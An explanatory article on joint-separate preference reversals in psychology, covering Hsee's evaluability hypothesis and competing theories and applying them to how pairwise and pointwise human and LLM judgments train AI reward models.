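# Joint and separate evaluation: how judgments change when options are compared side by side

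## Judging options alone and side by side

People judge some things alone and others side by side. A manager may interview one applicant this week or two on the same afternoon, and a teacher may mark a single essay or decide which of two is better. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have found many pairs of options whose ranking depends on how they are judged. People who see both options prefer one, but when different people each see only one option, the other gets higher ratings. This is called a joint-separate reversal. It now matters in practice for artificial intelligence, because developers train and rank language models on huge numbers of such judgments and collect them in both ways.

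A used music dictionary supplies the standard example. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 116 unpaid students at two Chicago universities to imagine that they were music majors in a second-hand bookshop, planning to spend between $10 and $50 on a music dictionary. Dictionary A had 10,000 entries and looked like new. Dictionary B had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. Some students read about both and said how much they would pay for each. Others read about A only, or about B only, and Hsee told them that the shop had just the one. The essay collection Read the Sequences gives the average prices:

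| | Dictionary A (10,000 entries, like new) | Dictionary B (20,000 entries, torn cover) |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $24 | $20 |
| Seen together | $19 | $27 |

The $8 gap in favour of B among students who saw both dictionaries was far too large to put down to chance (p < .001), but the evidence for the $4 gap in favour of A among students who saw only one was weak. A gap at least that large would turn up about one time in ten even if students valued the two dictionaries equally (p = .1). Part of the reason for the difference is that each student who saw both dictionaries priced both, so it does not matter whether that student is generous or stingy in general. The prices for dictionaries seen alone come from different people, whose different spending habits add noise.

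Hsee's main test compared the price gap between the dictionaries in the two conditions. B was $4 behind when students saw only one dictionary and $8 ahead when they saw both, a highly significant swing of $12 (t = 4.56, p < .001). The study therefore shows clearly that seeing both dictionaries changed their relative value. Students who see only one probably do value A more, but the $4 difference is small, and they may value the two about equally. The reversal is between groups, so no student contradicted themselves. Because students were assigned to the groups at random, we can infer that the same people would have priced the books differently under the other arrangement.

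Hsee's explanation, the evaluability hypothesis, is that a student who sees only one dictionary cannot tell whether 10,000 entries is many or few, but knows at once that a torn cover is bad.

### Evaluation mode and response scale

Hsee's paper calls the two arrangements joint and separate evaluation, and a 1999 review by Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, keeps those names. In joint evaluation, a person judges two or more options seen together. In separate evaluation, a person judges one option without seeing the others. In the pure form of separate evaluation, different people judge each option, as in the bookshop.

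Many everyday judgments fall between separate and joint evaluation. A house hunter who turns down everything on the market and then waits for new listings sees each new house alone, but remembers the earlier ones and will compare. This is sequential evaluation, in which the same person judges the options one after another. Hsee and colleagues count it as a kind of separate evaluation but warn that it has a joint flavour, since someone who judges a later option may recall the one before. The first option gets something close to a separate judgment and the second gets something closer to a joint one, so the order can matter. For this reason Hsee and colleagues treat the modes as a continuum, with most real decisions somewhere between the two ends. A judgment's place on the continuum depends on how much the judge knows or remembers about the alternatives.

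Evaluation mode is easy to confuse with the response scale, which is the form of the answer, such as a choice, a rating or a price. In the bookshop study, every student named a price and only the mode varied, so the scale cannot explain the shift in prices. Many other experiments change both mode and scale at once. In the study that first demonstrated the reversal, Bazerman, Loewenstein and White (1992) asked people which of two settlements of a dispute with a neighbour was more acceptable when they saw both, and asked them to rate each settlement when they saw one at a time. A difference between the two sets of answers could come from whether people saw the settlements together, from the switch between choosing and rating, or from both.

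The mix-up is hard to avoid because the two occur together outside the laboratory as well. A choice between options is always a joint evaluation, because the chooser has to consider both. Sellers usually price one item at a time, and teachers usually grade one essay at a time, but a price can also be a joint judgment, as it was for the students who priced both dictionaries. Psychologists had known since the early 1970s that people may choose one gamble and yet put a higher price on another. The usual explanations of that finding depend on the difference in response scale between choosing and pricing, so they cannot explain a reversal in which everyone answers in dollars.

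### Two options or two descriptions

The dictionaries themselves differed, since one had more entries and the other had a better cover. A framing effect, by contrast, is a change in judgment that comes from describing the same facts in different words. For example, one shopper might see minced beef labelled "75% lean" while another sees the same beef labelled "25% fat". If the first shopper expects the beef to taste better because of the label, that is a framing effect.

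Researchers can show people both labels, just as they can show people both dictionaries, but the comparison helps in a different way. A student who sees a second dictionary learns that 10,000 entries is on the low side, at least compared with this rival. A second label adds no information about the beef, but it can let the shopper notice that the two labels mean the same thing. A shopper who notices this has a reason to judge the two packs alike.

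The two cases also differ in what counts as a correct answer. The labels should be judged equally, and any remaining gap is an error as long as the shopper takes only the fat content from the label. With the dictionaries, consistency requires only that the ranking not depend on the display, which leaves open which ranking to keep. Most people would say that entries matter more than a cover in a reference book, and so would side with the joint judgment, but that view is about dictionaries and does not follow from the reversal itself. This one case therefore does not show that side-by-side judgment is better in general.

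### How AI developers collect judgments

A language model learns to produce text from an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it further to give answers that people want. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers most often collect judgments of the model's answers and train on those. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert's textbook on the method of that name, gives the core intuition that it is far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

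The judgments come in two basic forms. In pairwise comparison, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In pointwise scoring, a rater scores each answer on its own, say from 1 to 5. Lambert calls the choice between rankings and ratings the largest decision in collecting such data, and reports that common practice is to train on rankings. In an early tool from the AI company Anthropic, a worker talked with a model and chose between two possible replies. ChatGPT has at times shown users two answers to choose between, and the public website Arena does the same with answers from two different models, with a button for a tie. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's reply are a familiar form of pointwise scoring.

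Pairwise comparison is joint evaluation, and pointwise scoring is roughly separate evaluation. Three complications make it unsafe to infer from the data's format whether options were judged jointly or separately.

A score that looks like a rating of one answer may come from a side-by-side comparison. Many developers show raters two answers and ask them to mark their preference on a scale where 1 means that answer A is much better, 3 means a tie and 5 means that answer B is much better.

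Data that looks comparative can also come from separate judgments. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a method for building training data cheaply, produces records that consist of a prompt, a better answer and a worse answer. A language model scores each answer independently from 1 to 5 on truthfulness, instruction following, honesty and helpfulness, so no judge compares the answers side by side. *CriterAlign* (2026), a study of how to predict which of two pieces of code people prefer, reports that in most grading with rubrics, the judge likewise scores each candidate alone on every criterion, and the program then compares the totals. When the researchers had the judge compare the candidates directly on each criterion, one such method rose from at most 55.0% agreement with human preferences to 61.8%. That is a real gain, but the human preferences also came from comparing pairs, and a judge that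 works the same way as the people it imitates will agree with them more often, whether or not they were right about the code.

A person who scores a hundred answers in an afternoon remembers some of the earlier ones, so the evaluation is sequential regardless of the instructions. A language model that receives each answer in a fresh prompt has no access to the earlier ones, so its scores can come closer to pure separate evaluation than those of any person scoring many answers in a row. But graders often supply a point of comparison on purpose. In *RealMath-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models mark mathematics, the judge uses pointwise scoring, marking one student's solution at a time, but still has a rubric and a reference answer to compare it with.

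LLM judges are large language models (LLMs) that grade the outputs of language models. They are cheaper and faster than people, and developers often use them to replace or check human raters. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) used both LLM and human judges in a small comparison. The comparison covered two answers to each of 150 prompts, one from a model before a round of training and one from the same model afterwards. Four LLM judges and three non-expert people compared the anonymous answers. The people saw them in random order. The LLM judges saw each pair in both orders to guard against position bias, the tendency to favour an output because of where it appears in the pair.

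### From comparisons to a score

A pile of choices cannot train a model directly in the usual form of the method. Developers first turn it into a score, and the standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer to a prompt $x$ has some hidden score $r$, and that the chance that a rater prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

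With equal scores, each answer wins half the time. If $A$ is ahead by 1, it should win about 73% of comparisons, and if it is ahead by 2, about 88%. Developers train a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt and one answer and outputs a score. For each comparison in the data, the training procedure applies a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the rater's actual choice. The penalty is about 0.13 if that probability was 88% and about 2.1 if it was 12%. Lowering the total penalty pushes the scores of winners up and those of losers down. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

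The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 10 to the score of every answer to a prompt would not change the probabilities. A high score therefore does not by itself mean that an answer is good. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, thus describes a reward model as a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device". Lambert similarly points out that the chosen answer in the data is only better than the alternatives shown, and that every answer in a comparison may be wrong.

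The formula also has no place for a tie, and developers commonly reduce a graded preference to a plain win or loss before training. More important here, it gives an answer the same score whatever it is compared with, a limitation that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists along with several others. A single score can't represent the judgments of Hsee's students, who valued dictionary B at $20 alone and $27 beside A. A reward model that learns from side-by-side choices will tend to learn the joint ranking and then apply it to answers one at a time. The person who eventually uses the chatbot will usually see only one answer.

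The formula also doesn't record why a rater chose one answer over another. In the bookshop, comparison drew attention to the number of entries, which matters a great deal in a dictionary. Comparing two chatbot answers might similarly expose a mistake in one of them. But it might also draw attention to the fact that one is twice as long or has tidier headings, and an answer's score rises whether raters prefer it for its length or its accuracy. It is therefore unclear whether judging AI outputs in pairs corrects a bias toward conspicuous features or creates one.

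A second question is whether showing a rater both wordings of an answer removes the framing effect. Two answers can contain the same facts but differ in tone or emphasis, like the two labels on the beef, and a rater who sees only one may be swayed by its phrasing without knowing it.

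## Theories of why the ranking changes

According to the evaluability hypothesis, the ranking can change because the attributes on which options differ vary in evaluability, which is how easily a person can tell, without a comparison, whether a given value is good or bad. For a dictionary, a torn cover is easy to evaluate, but the number of entries is hard to evaluate. When people judge an option alone, they rely on the attributes they can easily evaluate. A second option makes the other attributes easier to evaluate too, which may change the ranking.

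### What a judge must know to read a value

Suppose one admissions officer at a business school rates an applicant who scored 610 on the GMAT, the usual entrance test, and another rates an otherwise identical applicant who scored 590. Both know that higher scores are better. Hsee and colleagues work out how far apart the two ratings will be, depending on what else the officers know.

Officers with no other information cannot tell whether either score is good. Their ratings are middling and vary widely between officers, but both applicants receive the same average rating, so a graph of average rating against score is flat.

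If the officers know the neutral point, the score that is neither good nor bad, the line becomes a step, with scores above that point looking good and scores below it looking bad. If the average is 500 and they take that as neutral, the applicants with 590 and 610 look about equally good. If the average is 600 and they take that as neutral, the applicant with 610 looks good and the one with 590 looks bad.

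Officers who know the best and worst possible scores can place any score between them, so their ratings rise with the score. The ratings rise faster when the range is narrow, because 20 points is a fifth of the distance from 550 to 650 but only a twentieth of the distance from 400 to 800. Officers who know the whole distribution can judge a score more precisely, by the share of applicants it beats.

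Real curves are less simple. People who have never heard of the GMAT still guess that a score of zero is bad, so the flat line tilts a little. People who know only the average assume that 601 is barely above it and 700 is well above it, so the step becomes an S-shaped curve. People who know only the range tend to treat its midpoint as neutral. Hsee and colleagues asked people to rate an applicant with a made-up exam score and varied what the raters knew. The ratings roughly followed these shapes.

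Evaluability depends on the judge and the situation as much as on the attribute. A GMAT score is easy to evaluate for an experienced admissions officer but hard for almost everyone else. Even an attribute in familiar units can be hard to evaluate, as when a traveller in an unfamiliar country has no idea whether $50 is a good price for a hotel room. Yes-or-no attributes, such as whether a vase is broken, are usually easy because the judge knows which answer is better.

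People who judge an option on its own often compare it with others in its category. Hsee and colleagues use this idea, which comes from Kahneman and Miller's norm theory, to explain reversals between unrelated things. In one study, people who considered only cyanide fishing in Asian coral reefs thought it more important than other people, who considered only multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, among the elderly, thought the disease. People who saw both put the disease first. Cyanide fishing ranks high among environmental problems and multiple myeloma ranks low among health problems, and people think of those rankings when they see each problem alone. When they see the two together, they compare a human disease with damage to a reef.

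Hsee and Zhang (2010) later widened the hypothesis into general evaluability theory, which concerns when people respond to differences in an attribute. They added a third factor, nature, to evaluation mode and knowledge. Nature refers to whether people have an inborn standard for judging the attribute. People can tell that a room is freezing without comparing it to another room, but the size of a diamond means little to someone who has never shopped for one. The theory predicts that a side-by-side display will change judgments of room temperature very little and judgments of diamond size a good deal, at least until the buyer learns about diamonds.

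### From one attribute to a reversal

A reversal needs two attributes that pull in opposite directions. Hsee and colleagues call the option that wins in joint evaluation J and the one that wins in separate evaluation S. The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Let J be better on a hard attribute by an amount worth $H$, and let S be better on an easy attribute by an amount worth $E$. The judge registers all of the easy difference but only a share $h$ of the hard one. Then

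$$\text{J's lead} = hH - E$$

Take $H = 10$ and $E = 4$. If judges who see one option register 20% of the hard difference, J's lead is $0.2 \times 10 - 4 = -2$, and S wins. If judges who see both options register all of it, J's lead is $10 - 4 = 6$. For the ranking to reverse, the lead has to be negative in separate evaluation and positive in joint evaluation, which gives the condition

$$h_{\text{separate}} < \frac{E}{H} < h_{\text{joint}}$$

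Here $E/H$ is 0.4. A judge who could register half of the hard difference when seeing each option alone would put J ahead by 1, and there would be no reversal. This fits an experiment in which Hsee removed a reversal between two CD players by telling people the range of an obscure measure of sound distortion. There is also no reversal if the easy difference is worth more than the hard one, because S wins even when the judge registers all of the hard difference.

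The dictionary prices show that such data cannot determine how much of a difference people register when they see only one option. Students priced Dictionary B $4 below A when they saw one dictionary and $8 above it when they saw both. If students who saw both registered the full difference in entries, the part that the other students missed was worth $12. If those other students registered none of the difference, the extra 10,000 entries were worth $12 and the intact cover $4. If they registered 20% of it, the figures are $15 and $7. If they registered half, the figures are $24 and $16. All three versions reproduce the observed gaps exactly.

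Only a separate measure of evaluability can narrow this down. Hsee took one in a hiring study in which students set salaries for one or both of two programmers. One had better grades, and the other had written more programs in an unfamiliar language. Students who saw only one programmer then rated, from 1 to 4, whether they had any idea how good each qualification was. The ratings averaged 3.7 for grades and 2.1 for programming experience, so experience was harder to evaluate, as the hypothesis requires. Hsee and colleagues acknowledge that in most studies researchers assume which attribute is hard to evaluate. The assumption is often plausible, as with dictionary entries, but it allows researchers to label the attributes after seeing which way the ranking moved.

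### When the newly visible difference is trivial

In the numerical example, joint evaluation gave the better answer because the hard attribute really was worth 10, but such an attribute can be worth much less. Hsee and colleagues imagine a shop with two models of loudspeaker at the same price. One is ugly but sounds slightly better because it has lower distortion. In the shop, the customer can play one straight after the other and hear the difference. A customer who buys the ugly pair has nothing to compare it with at home, so they can't notice the difference in sound, but they see the ugly cabinets every day.

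Suppose that the better sound is worth 1 to this customer at home and the better looks are worth 4. If the customer also counts the sound as worth 1 in the shop, the ugly speakers still trail by 3. The mistake happens only if comparison inflates the difference in sound. If the customer counts the sound as worth 6 in the shop, the ugly speakers lead by 2, and the customer buys the pair that is worse by 3 at home. In the model, the share $h$ has risen to 600%. Psychologists later named this kind of overcounting distinction bias.

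The loudspeaker example is a thought experiment, and Hsee and colleagues note that it does not apply to every buyer. A buyer whose neighbour owns the other model might compare the two again, and some buyers have aims other than their own enjoyment. Even so, the joint ranking can be wrong. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, accepts that evaluability is a common cause of reversals but leaves open whether joint or separate evaluation is reliable.

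The hypothesis also suggests why comparing chatbot answers might both expose mistakes and exaggerate trivial differences. A wrong date is hard to spot alone, but a second answer with a different date gives the rater a reason to check. Similarly, few readers could say whether 300 words is long for a given question, but next to a 150-word answer it is plainly long, even if the extra words are padding. Which effect is larger depends on how the two answers differ.

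### Wants, shoulds and reasons

Evaluability concerns what judges can interpret, whereas Bazerman, Tenbrunsel and Wade-Benzoni (1998) proposed that evaluation mode changes which motives people act on. Their explanation fits the dispute between neighbours in which researchers first found a reversal. One settlement gave the respondent $600 and the neighbour $800, and another gave each of them $500. When people compared the settlements side by side, 75% found the first more acceptable, but when they rated them one at a time, 71% rated the second higher.

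According to the evaluability account, people who see only one settlement cannot tell whether $600 is a good result, but they can easily see that the neighbour is getting more. Bazerman and colleagues' want/should account is that people *want* equal treatment but think they *should* take the larger sum. When they see one settlement alone, they are free to act on what they want. When they see both, it is clear that insisting on equality would cost them $100, so they do what they think they should.

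The two accounts make different predictions when respondents learn what such disputes usually settle for. Evaluability predicts a smaller reversal, because respondents can then tell whether $600 is good. The want/should account gives no reason for any change. Hsee and colleagues similarly object that it cannot explain why information about an attribute's range eliminates a reversal. They also object that it is often hard to say in advance which attribute is the want and which is the should. It is unclear, for instance, whether an employer wants good grades and should care about experience, or the other way round. Even in the neighbours' dispute, many people would call fairness the should and money the want.

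The evaluability hypothesis also has trouble explaining similar reversals among business students, who judged job offers that differed in salary and in how fairly the company treated people. These students have a good idea of what graduates earn, so salary should not be hard to evaluate alone. Hsee and colleagues reply that comparison may have made the salaries even easier to evaluate. Perhaps it did, but comparison could make almost any attribute a little easier to evaluate, and the hypothesis rules out much less if a small improvement is always enough to explain a reversal. Hsee and colleagues concede that the want/should explanation may account for the reversals between money and fairness, either alone or together with evaluability.

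Li and Hsee (2019) address a problem with nearly all of this evidence in *Beyond preference reversal*. When two options differ on two attributes, researchers cannot tell from a reversal which attribute's influence changed. Suppose the extra dictionary entries were worth $10 to every student, and the intact cover was worth $14 to those who saw one book but only $2 to those who saw both. B would then trail by $4 when the books were seen separately and lead by $8 when they were seen together, as it did, even though nobody had trouble evaluating the entries.

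Li and Hsee used options that differ on a single attribute, and classified attributes by evaluability, meaning how easy they are to evaluate alone, and justifiability, meaning whether people believe they should base the decision on them. Whether a programmer has written 100 or 200 programs is a proper thing to consider but hard to evaluate alone, so it should matter more in joint evaluation. Membership of a minority group that faces discrimination is easy to notice, but most people think it should not count, so Li and Hsee predict that it will matter more in separate evaluation. Their four experiments supported both predictions. One took place in a naturally occurring setting, and another varied evaluability and justifiability independently.

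The original evaluability hypothesis does not explain why group membership has less influence when applicants are compared side by side. It implies that comparison adds little to the influence of an attribute that is easy to evaluate, but gives no reason for that influence to shrink. A plausible reason is that someone who prefers one of two applicants with identical qualifications has no other difference to justify the choice, whereas a low rating of a single applicant can seem to be a judgment of that person's abilities.

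For AI outputs, the prediction therefore depends partly on what the rater believes should count. A flattering tone is easy to notice in a single answer, and a rater who thinks flattery should not earn marks would give it less weight when comparing two answers. If the rater regards a longer answer as more thorough, length is hard to evaluate in a single answer and seems a legitimate reason to prefer one answer over another. Attributes with both of these properties gain the most weight from comparison.

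### Salience, focusing and relative thinking

Economists have developed models in which the weight people give an attribute depends on the other options in view. Most of these models were designed to explain choices from a set rather than joint-separate reversals, but they suggest why a side-by-side judgment might go wrong even when every attribute is familiar.

In the salience theory of Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, people give extra weight to whichever attribute of an option stands out most from the average of the set. One measure they use for a value $a$ and an average $\bar{a}$ is

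$$\sigma(a,\bar{a}) = \frac{|a-\bar{a}|}{a+\bar{a}}$$

In their wine example, a shop sells one bottle for $10 and a better one for $20. Suppose a drinker rates their quality at 20 and 30. For the better bottle, the salience of price is $5/35$, or about 0.14, and the salience of quality is $5/55$, or about 0.09. Price stands out more, which favours the cheaper bottle. A restaurant charges $50 and $60 for the same two wines. The salience of the better bottle's price falls to $5/115$, or about 0.04, so quality now stands out more and the drinker may switch to the better bottle, even though it still costs $10 more. Evaluability does not explain the switch if the drinker knows what wine costs in both places.

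In Kőszegi and Szeidl's model of focusing, the wider the range of the options on an attribute, the more weight people give each unit of difference. Bushong, Rabin and Schwartzstein's model of relative thinking assumes the opposite, that a fixed difference seems smaller when the range is wide. In their model, a large difference still counts for more in total than a small one, but by less than it should.

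With two options and two attributes, both models predict that a person will choose the better option, because a difference worth 10 beats a difference worth 4 under either one. The models' predictions differ when one option has a single large advantage and the other has several small ones. For example, suppose one chatbot answer is correct on a point where another is wrong, an advantage worth 10. The other answer has a clearer layout, a warmer tone, a better example and a shorter introduction, each worth 2.5, so the two answers are equally good overall. If a rater counts each difference as its square, a simple form of focusing, the correct answer wins by 100 to 25. If the rater counts each difference as its square root, a simple form of relative thinking, the polished answer wins by about 6.3 to 3.2.

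Experiments don't settle which rule people follow. Researchers often test the models by adding a third option that widens the range of one attribute. Dean, Enke and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Points as Information*, describe the results as divided, although a wider range seems to give an attribute more weight, as focusing models predict, when the options have more than a few attributes. That would make pairwise comparison slightly more reliable when the largest difference between two answers is also the most important one, and less reliable when the largest difference is in length.

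All three models are incomplete as explanations of joint-separate reversals. When an option appears alone, there is no range or contrast, so the theorist must assume what the judge compares it with from memory, and different assumptions can give different predictions. Evaluability explains more about separate evaluation, which is the part that the model of the dictionaries had to account for.

### The second option as information

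In the theories described so far, the second option changes which attributes judges can interpret, which motive they follow or how they weigh the attributes. Sher and McKenzie (2014) argued for a simpler explanation, that the second option changes what judges believe about the world. Someone who has never heard of a programming language does not know how many programs a typical applicant has written in it. Learning that one applicant has written 70 gives them some evidence about how many other applicants have written.

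Suppose a judge estimates the typical level of experience by averaging the applicants seen so far. A judge who sees only the applicant with 70 programs guesses that 70 is typical and finds this applicant ordinary. A judge who sees only an applicant with 10 programs guesses 10 and also finds the applicant ordinary, which reproduces the flat line of the GMAT example. A judge who sees both guesses 40, so one applicant is well above typical and the other well below. All three judges apply the same standard, preferring people with above-average experience, and give experience the same importance.

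*Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2018) describes how Sher and McKenzie tested this with a version of Hsee's hiring problem. Candidate A had a grade average of 3.8 and had written 10 programs in a fictitious language called YT. Candidate B had an average of 3.1 and had written 70. Some undergraduates saw A, some saw B and some saw both. They set salaries and estimated the low, average and high levels of YT experience among the job's applicants. The salaries showed the usual reversal. The estimates of experience differed markedly between the groups, and each group's estimates were close to the levels it had seen.

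The second stage tested whether beliefs alone could produce the reversal. New participants each evaluated one candidate and received an earlier participant's estimates as background information. The ranking of A and B by the salaries they set still reversed, depending on whether the estimates came from someone who had seen one candidate or both. The beliefs people form from a set of options can therefore produce the reversal even when the person judging makes no side-by-side comparison.

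The experiment is strong evidence that such beliefs can cause a reversal, but weaker evidence that they are the whole cause when people see both options, because a written estimate of the average may influence people more than the vague impression it came from. Still, the experiment weakens the case for calling people who show a reversal inconsistent, because that charge assumes everyone had the same information, and in these studies they did not. Similarly, a buyer who offers less for a used car after seeing the rest of the lot hasn't contradicted the earlier offer, because the other cars provided new information.

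McKenzie and colleagues therefore expect joint evaluation to be better than separate evaluation when the options shown are a fair sample, and possibly worse when they are not. For example, a 10,000-entry dictionary looks comprehensive when a shop puts it beside a 2,000-entry pocket edition. McKenzie and colleagues suggest stating the true average when the display is unrepresentative. Two answers from the same language model could also be unrepresentative, for instance if both are far longer than the question requires and the rater takes that length as normal.

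McKenzie and colleagues state that their argument applies only when an attribute is unfamiliar, so it does not explain several reversals and related shifts. In Li and Hsee's hiring example, an employer learns nothing from a second applicant about what membership of a minority group means, yet membership has less influence in joint evaluation. The loudspeakers are another exception, because the customer gets accurate information about the sound by comparing them in the shop and still buys the wrong pair.

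Cases are harder to classify when one option is better in every respect that matters. Hsee (1998) asked people to value dinnerware sets in a clearance sale. One set had 24 pieces, all intact. The other had the same 24, seven more intact pieces and nine broken ones. People who saw only the smaller set valued it more highly than people who saw only the larger set valued that one, but people who saw both preferred the larger. Information can explain part of this, since someone who sees only the larger set may infer that 40 intact pieces is normal and that 31 falls short. But a buyer could throw away the broken pieces and still have seven more than the smaller set contains, and the number of guests they can serve doesn't depend on the size of a normal set. The separate ranking is therefore wrong, even though each buyer's valuation may be understandable given what that buyer saw.

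### Uncertainty about worth

A judge may know exactly how an option compares with the market and still not know how much the difference is worth. The model in *Reference Points as Information* concerns this kind of uncertainty. Dean and colleagues assume that the judge starts with an expectation of what an attribute will be worth, $m$, and then forms a noisy impression, $s$, of what this option's value is worth. The judge combines the two:

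$$\text{estimate} = \lambda s + (1-\lambda)m, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\sigma_p^2}{\sigma_p^2+\sigma_\epsilon^2}$$

Here $\sigma_p^2$ is the variance of the judge's prior beliefs and $\sigma_\epsilon^2$ is the variance of the noise. When the impression is very noisy, a sensible judge mostly ignores it and stays near the expectation. If the noise has four times the variance of the prior, $\lambda$ is 0.2, and two options whose true difference is 10 will look only 2 apart on average. Reasonable caution therefore produces the 20% share that the numerical example assumed.

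In joint evaluation, the judge also learns which option is better on each attribute. People are much better at such comparisons than at absolute judgments. For example, they can tell which of two weights is heavier more easily than they can tell how heavy either is. Dean and colleagues assume that the judge uses each option as a reference point for the other. Learning that J is better on an attribute raises the estimate for J and lowers the one for S, and the adjustment is larger when the judge was initially more uncertain. Attributes that are hard to judge therefore gain more from comparison than easy ones, as the evaluability hypothesis requires.

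The model also explains why comparison can exaggerate a trivial difference. Suppose the judge has the same estimate for both options on some attribute, with independent normal uncertainty of standard deviation $\sigma$ around each. On learning only that J is better, the judge should expect a gap of $2\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 1.13 standard deviations. Because this figure doesn't depend on the size of the real gap, the judge will overestimate tiny differences and underestimate very large ones. The effect is weaker in Dean and colleagues' full model, where the judge sometimes mistakes which option is better, more often when the two are close. The judge still overreacts to small differences as long as such mistakes are not too common. A customer who can hear that one loudspeaker is better, but can't tell how much the difference will matter at home, could overpay for the sound without making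 any error in reasoning.

A testable implication is that comparisons should sway people less when they are surer of their own valuations. Dean and colleagues cite experiments by Graeber and Enke (2026) in which a comparison point had less influence when the experimenters reduced people's uncertainty about the decision. This supports the general mechanism, though the experiments did not test joint-separate reversals.

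In the extreme case, the judge can see which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. If the judge is equally unsure about every attribute, the best available rule is to choose the option that is better on more of them. Suppose a rater regards length, warmth, tidiness and accuracy as merits. If one answer is longer, warmer and tidier and the other is more accurate, the rater would then prefer the less accurate answer by three advantages to one.

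## Laboratory experiments and their replications

Most of the evidence for joint-separate reversals comes from short questionnaires that students filled in during the 1990s. Typically, students read about one or two imaginary options and gave a price, a salary or a rating. Researchers have since repeated several of these experiments with larger samples, and the effect of comparison has replicated better than the complete reversal.

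### Neighbours, programmers and politicians

In a 1992 study by Bazerman, Loewenstein and White, as Hsee and colleagues describe it, participants took the side of one of two homeowners in a dispute over a vacant lot between their houses. They judged ways of splitting either the revenue from selling the lot or a tax bill on it. The settlements varied in how much the homeowner received and whether the neighbour received the same or more. When participants compared the settlements, most preferred $600 for themselves and $800 for the neighbour to $500 each, but when they saw one settlement at a time, 71% rated $500 each higher.

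The switch from choosing to rating may have caused part of this shift. The 71% figure also implies that each person rated both settlements, since nobody can rank two options after seeing only one. The study therefore compared joint evaluation with sequential evaluation.

Hsee's hiring study avoided both problems. He asked 112 students at the University of Illinois at Chicago to imagine that they owned a consulting firm and needed a programmer to work in a language called KY, for between $20,000 and $40,000 a year. One candidate had written 70 KY programs in two years and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5. The other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. Every student named a salary, and those in the separate conditions saw only one candidate. These were the average salaries:

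| | 70 programs, grades of 3.0 | 10 programs, grades of 4.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Seen alone | $26,800 | $32,700 |
| Seen together | $33,200 | $31,200 |

The candidate with more experience gained $6,400 from the comparison, while the one with better grades lost only $1,500, which fits the evaluability hypothesis. The study also avoids an objection to the dictionary experiment, because both attributes here are numbers. In the dictionary experiment, the attribute that was easy to evaluate was yes-or-no (a torn cover) and the hard one was a number.

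However, each experiment gives strong evidence for only one of the two rankings that make up the reversal. In the candidate experiment, the evidence was strong for the $5,900 gap between candidates seen alone (p < .001) but weak for the $2,000 gap between candidates seen together (p = .1). In the dictionary experiment, it was strong for the joint ranking and weak for the separate one. Both experiments still show clearly that comparison changed the options' relative value.

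A 1999 review by Hsee and colleagues describes other reversals of this kind. In one study by Hsee, people judged two four-year salary plans. Those who saw both slightly preferred the plan that paid more but fell each year, while those who saw only one favoured the plan that paid less but rose. In a study by Lowenthal, people voted in imaginary elections between two candidates. They chose the one who would create 5,000 jobs but had a conviction for a minor crime over the one who would create 1,000 jobs and had a clean record. When people rated the candidates separately, the one with the clean record got higher ratings. Lowenthal's study again changed the task from choosing to rating, as well as changing whether people saw the options together. Both studies were still working papers at the time of the review.

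### Changing what people know

A stronger test of evaluability keeps the options the same and changes what people know about an attribute. Hsee and colleagues did this for a single attribute with 294 students, who imagined working in a university admissions office. Each student rated the potential of a foreign applicant named Jane, who had taken a fictitious exam in her own country. Jane's score was 1,100, 1,200, 1,300 or 1,400, depending on the version of the questionnaire. Some students knew nothing else about the scores, some knew that the average was 1,250, and some knew that the worst score was 1,100 and the best 1,400. Their average ratings, from 0 (extremely poor) to 10 (extremely good), were as follows:

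| What the students knew | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about other scores | 5.13 | 5.20 | 5.54 | 5.84 |
| The average | 4.56 | 4.71 | 6.40 | 6.84 |
| The best and worst scores | 3.04 | 3.98 | 6.52 | 8.30 |

Students with no background information rated the best and worst applicants 0.7 points apart. The difference was 2.3 points among students who knew the average score and 5.3 among those who knew the range. Students who knew the average mostly distinguished scores above it from scores below it, while those who knew the range distinguished all four scores.

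The slight rise in the top row could be chance, but the experiment had only about 25 students per version, too few to detect a small effect. It shows that background knowledge affects how much a score counts in separate evaluation. Because it had no joint condition, it does not show whether such knowledge removes a reversal.

Hsee's 1996 paper includes two experiments that do test this. In one, 98 students saw either one or both of two televisions and said how much they would pay for each one they saw. One television had a clarity rating of 90 and a warranty rating of 9, and the other had ratings of 40 and 18. At first the students knew only that higher numbers were better, and they would pay more for the clearer television in both joint and separate evaluation, although the difference in separate evaluation could have been due to chance. Hsee then told the same students that the warranty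 rating was the length of the warranty in months. This time they would still pay more for the clearer television in joint evaluation, but more for the one with the longer warranty in separate evaluation.

That result fits the hypothesis, but the longer warranty's lead was again weak (p = .12). Every student also answered the less informative version first, so answering twice may have changed some of the prices they gave. Students who learned that a rating of 9 meant nine months also learned what the number measured, not only how to judge it.

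The other experiment, on CD changers (players that hold several discs), is the strongest causal test of the hypothesis. One machine held 5 discs and had total harmonic distortion of 0.003%. The other held 20 discs and had distortion of 0.01%. All 202 students read that distortion was a measure of sound quality and that less was better. Some also read that most models on the market ranged from 0.002%, the best, to 0.012%, the worst. These were the average prices they would pay:

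| | 5 discs, 0.003% distortion | 20 discs, 0.01% distortion |
|---|---|---|
| **Range not given** | | |
| Seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Seen together | $228 | $204 |
| **Range given** | | |
| Seen alone | $222 | $177 |
| Seen together | $222 | $186 |

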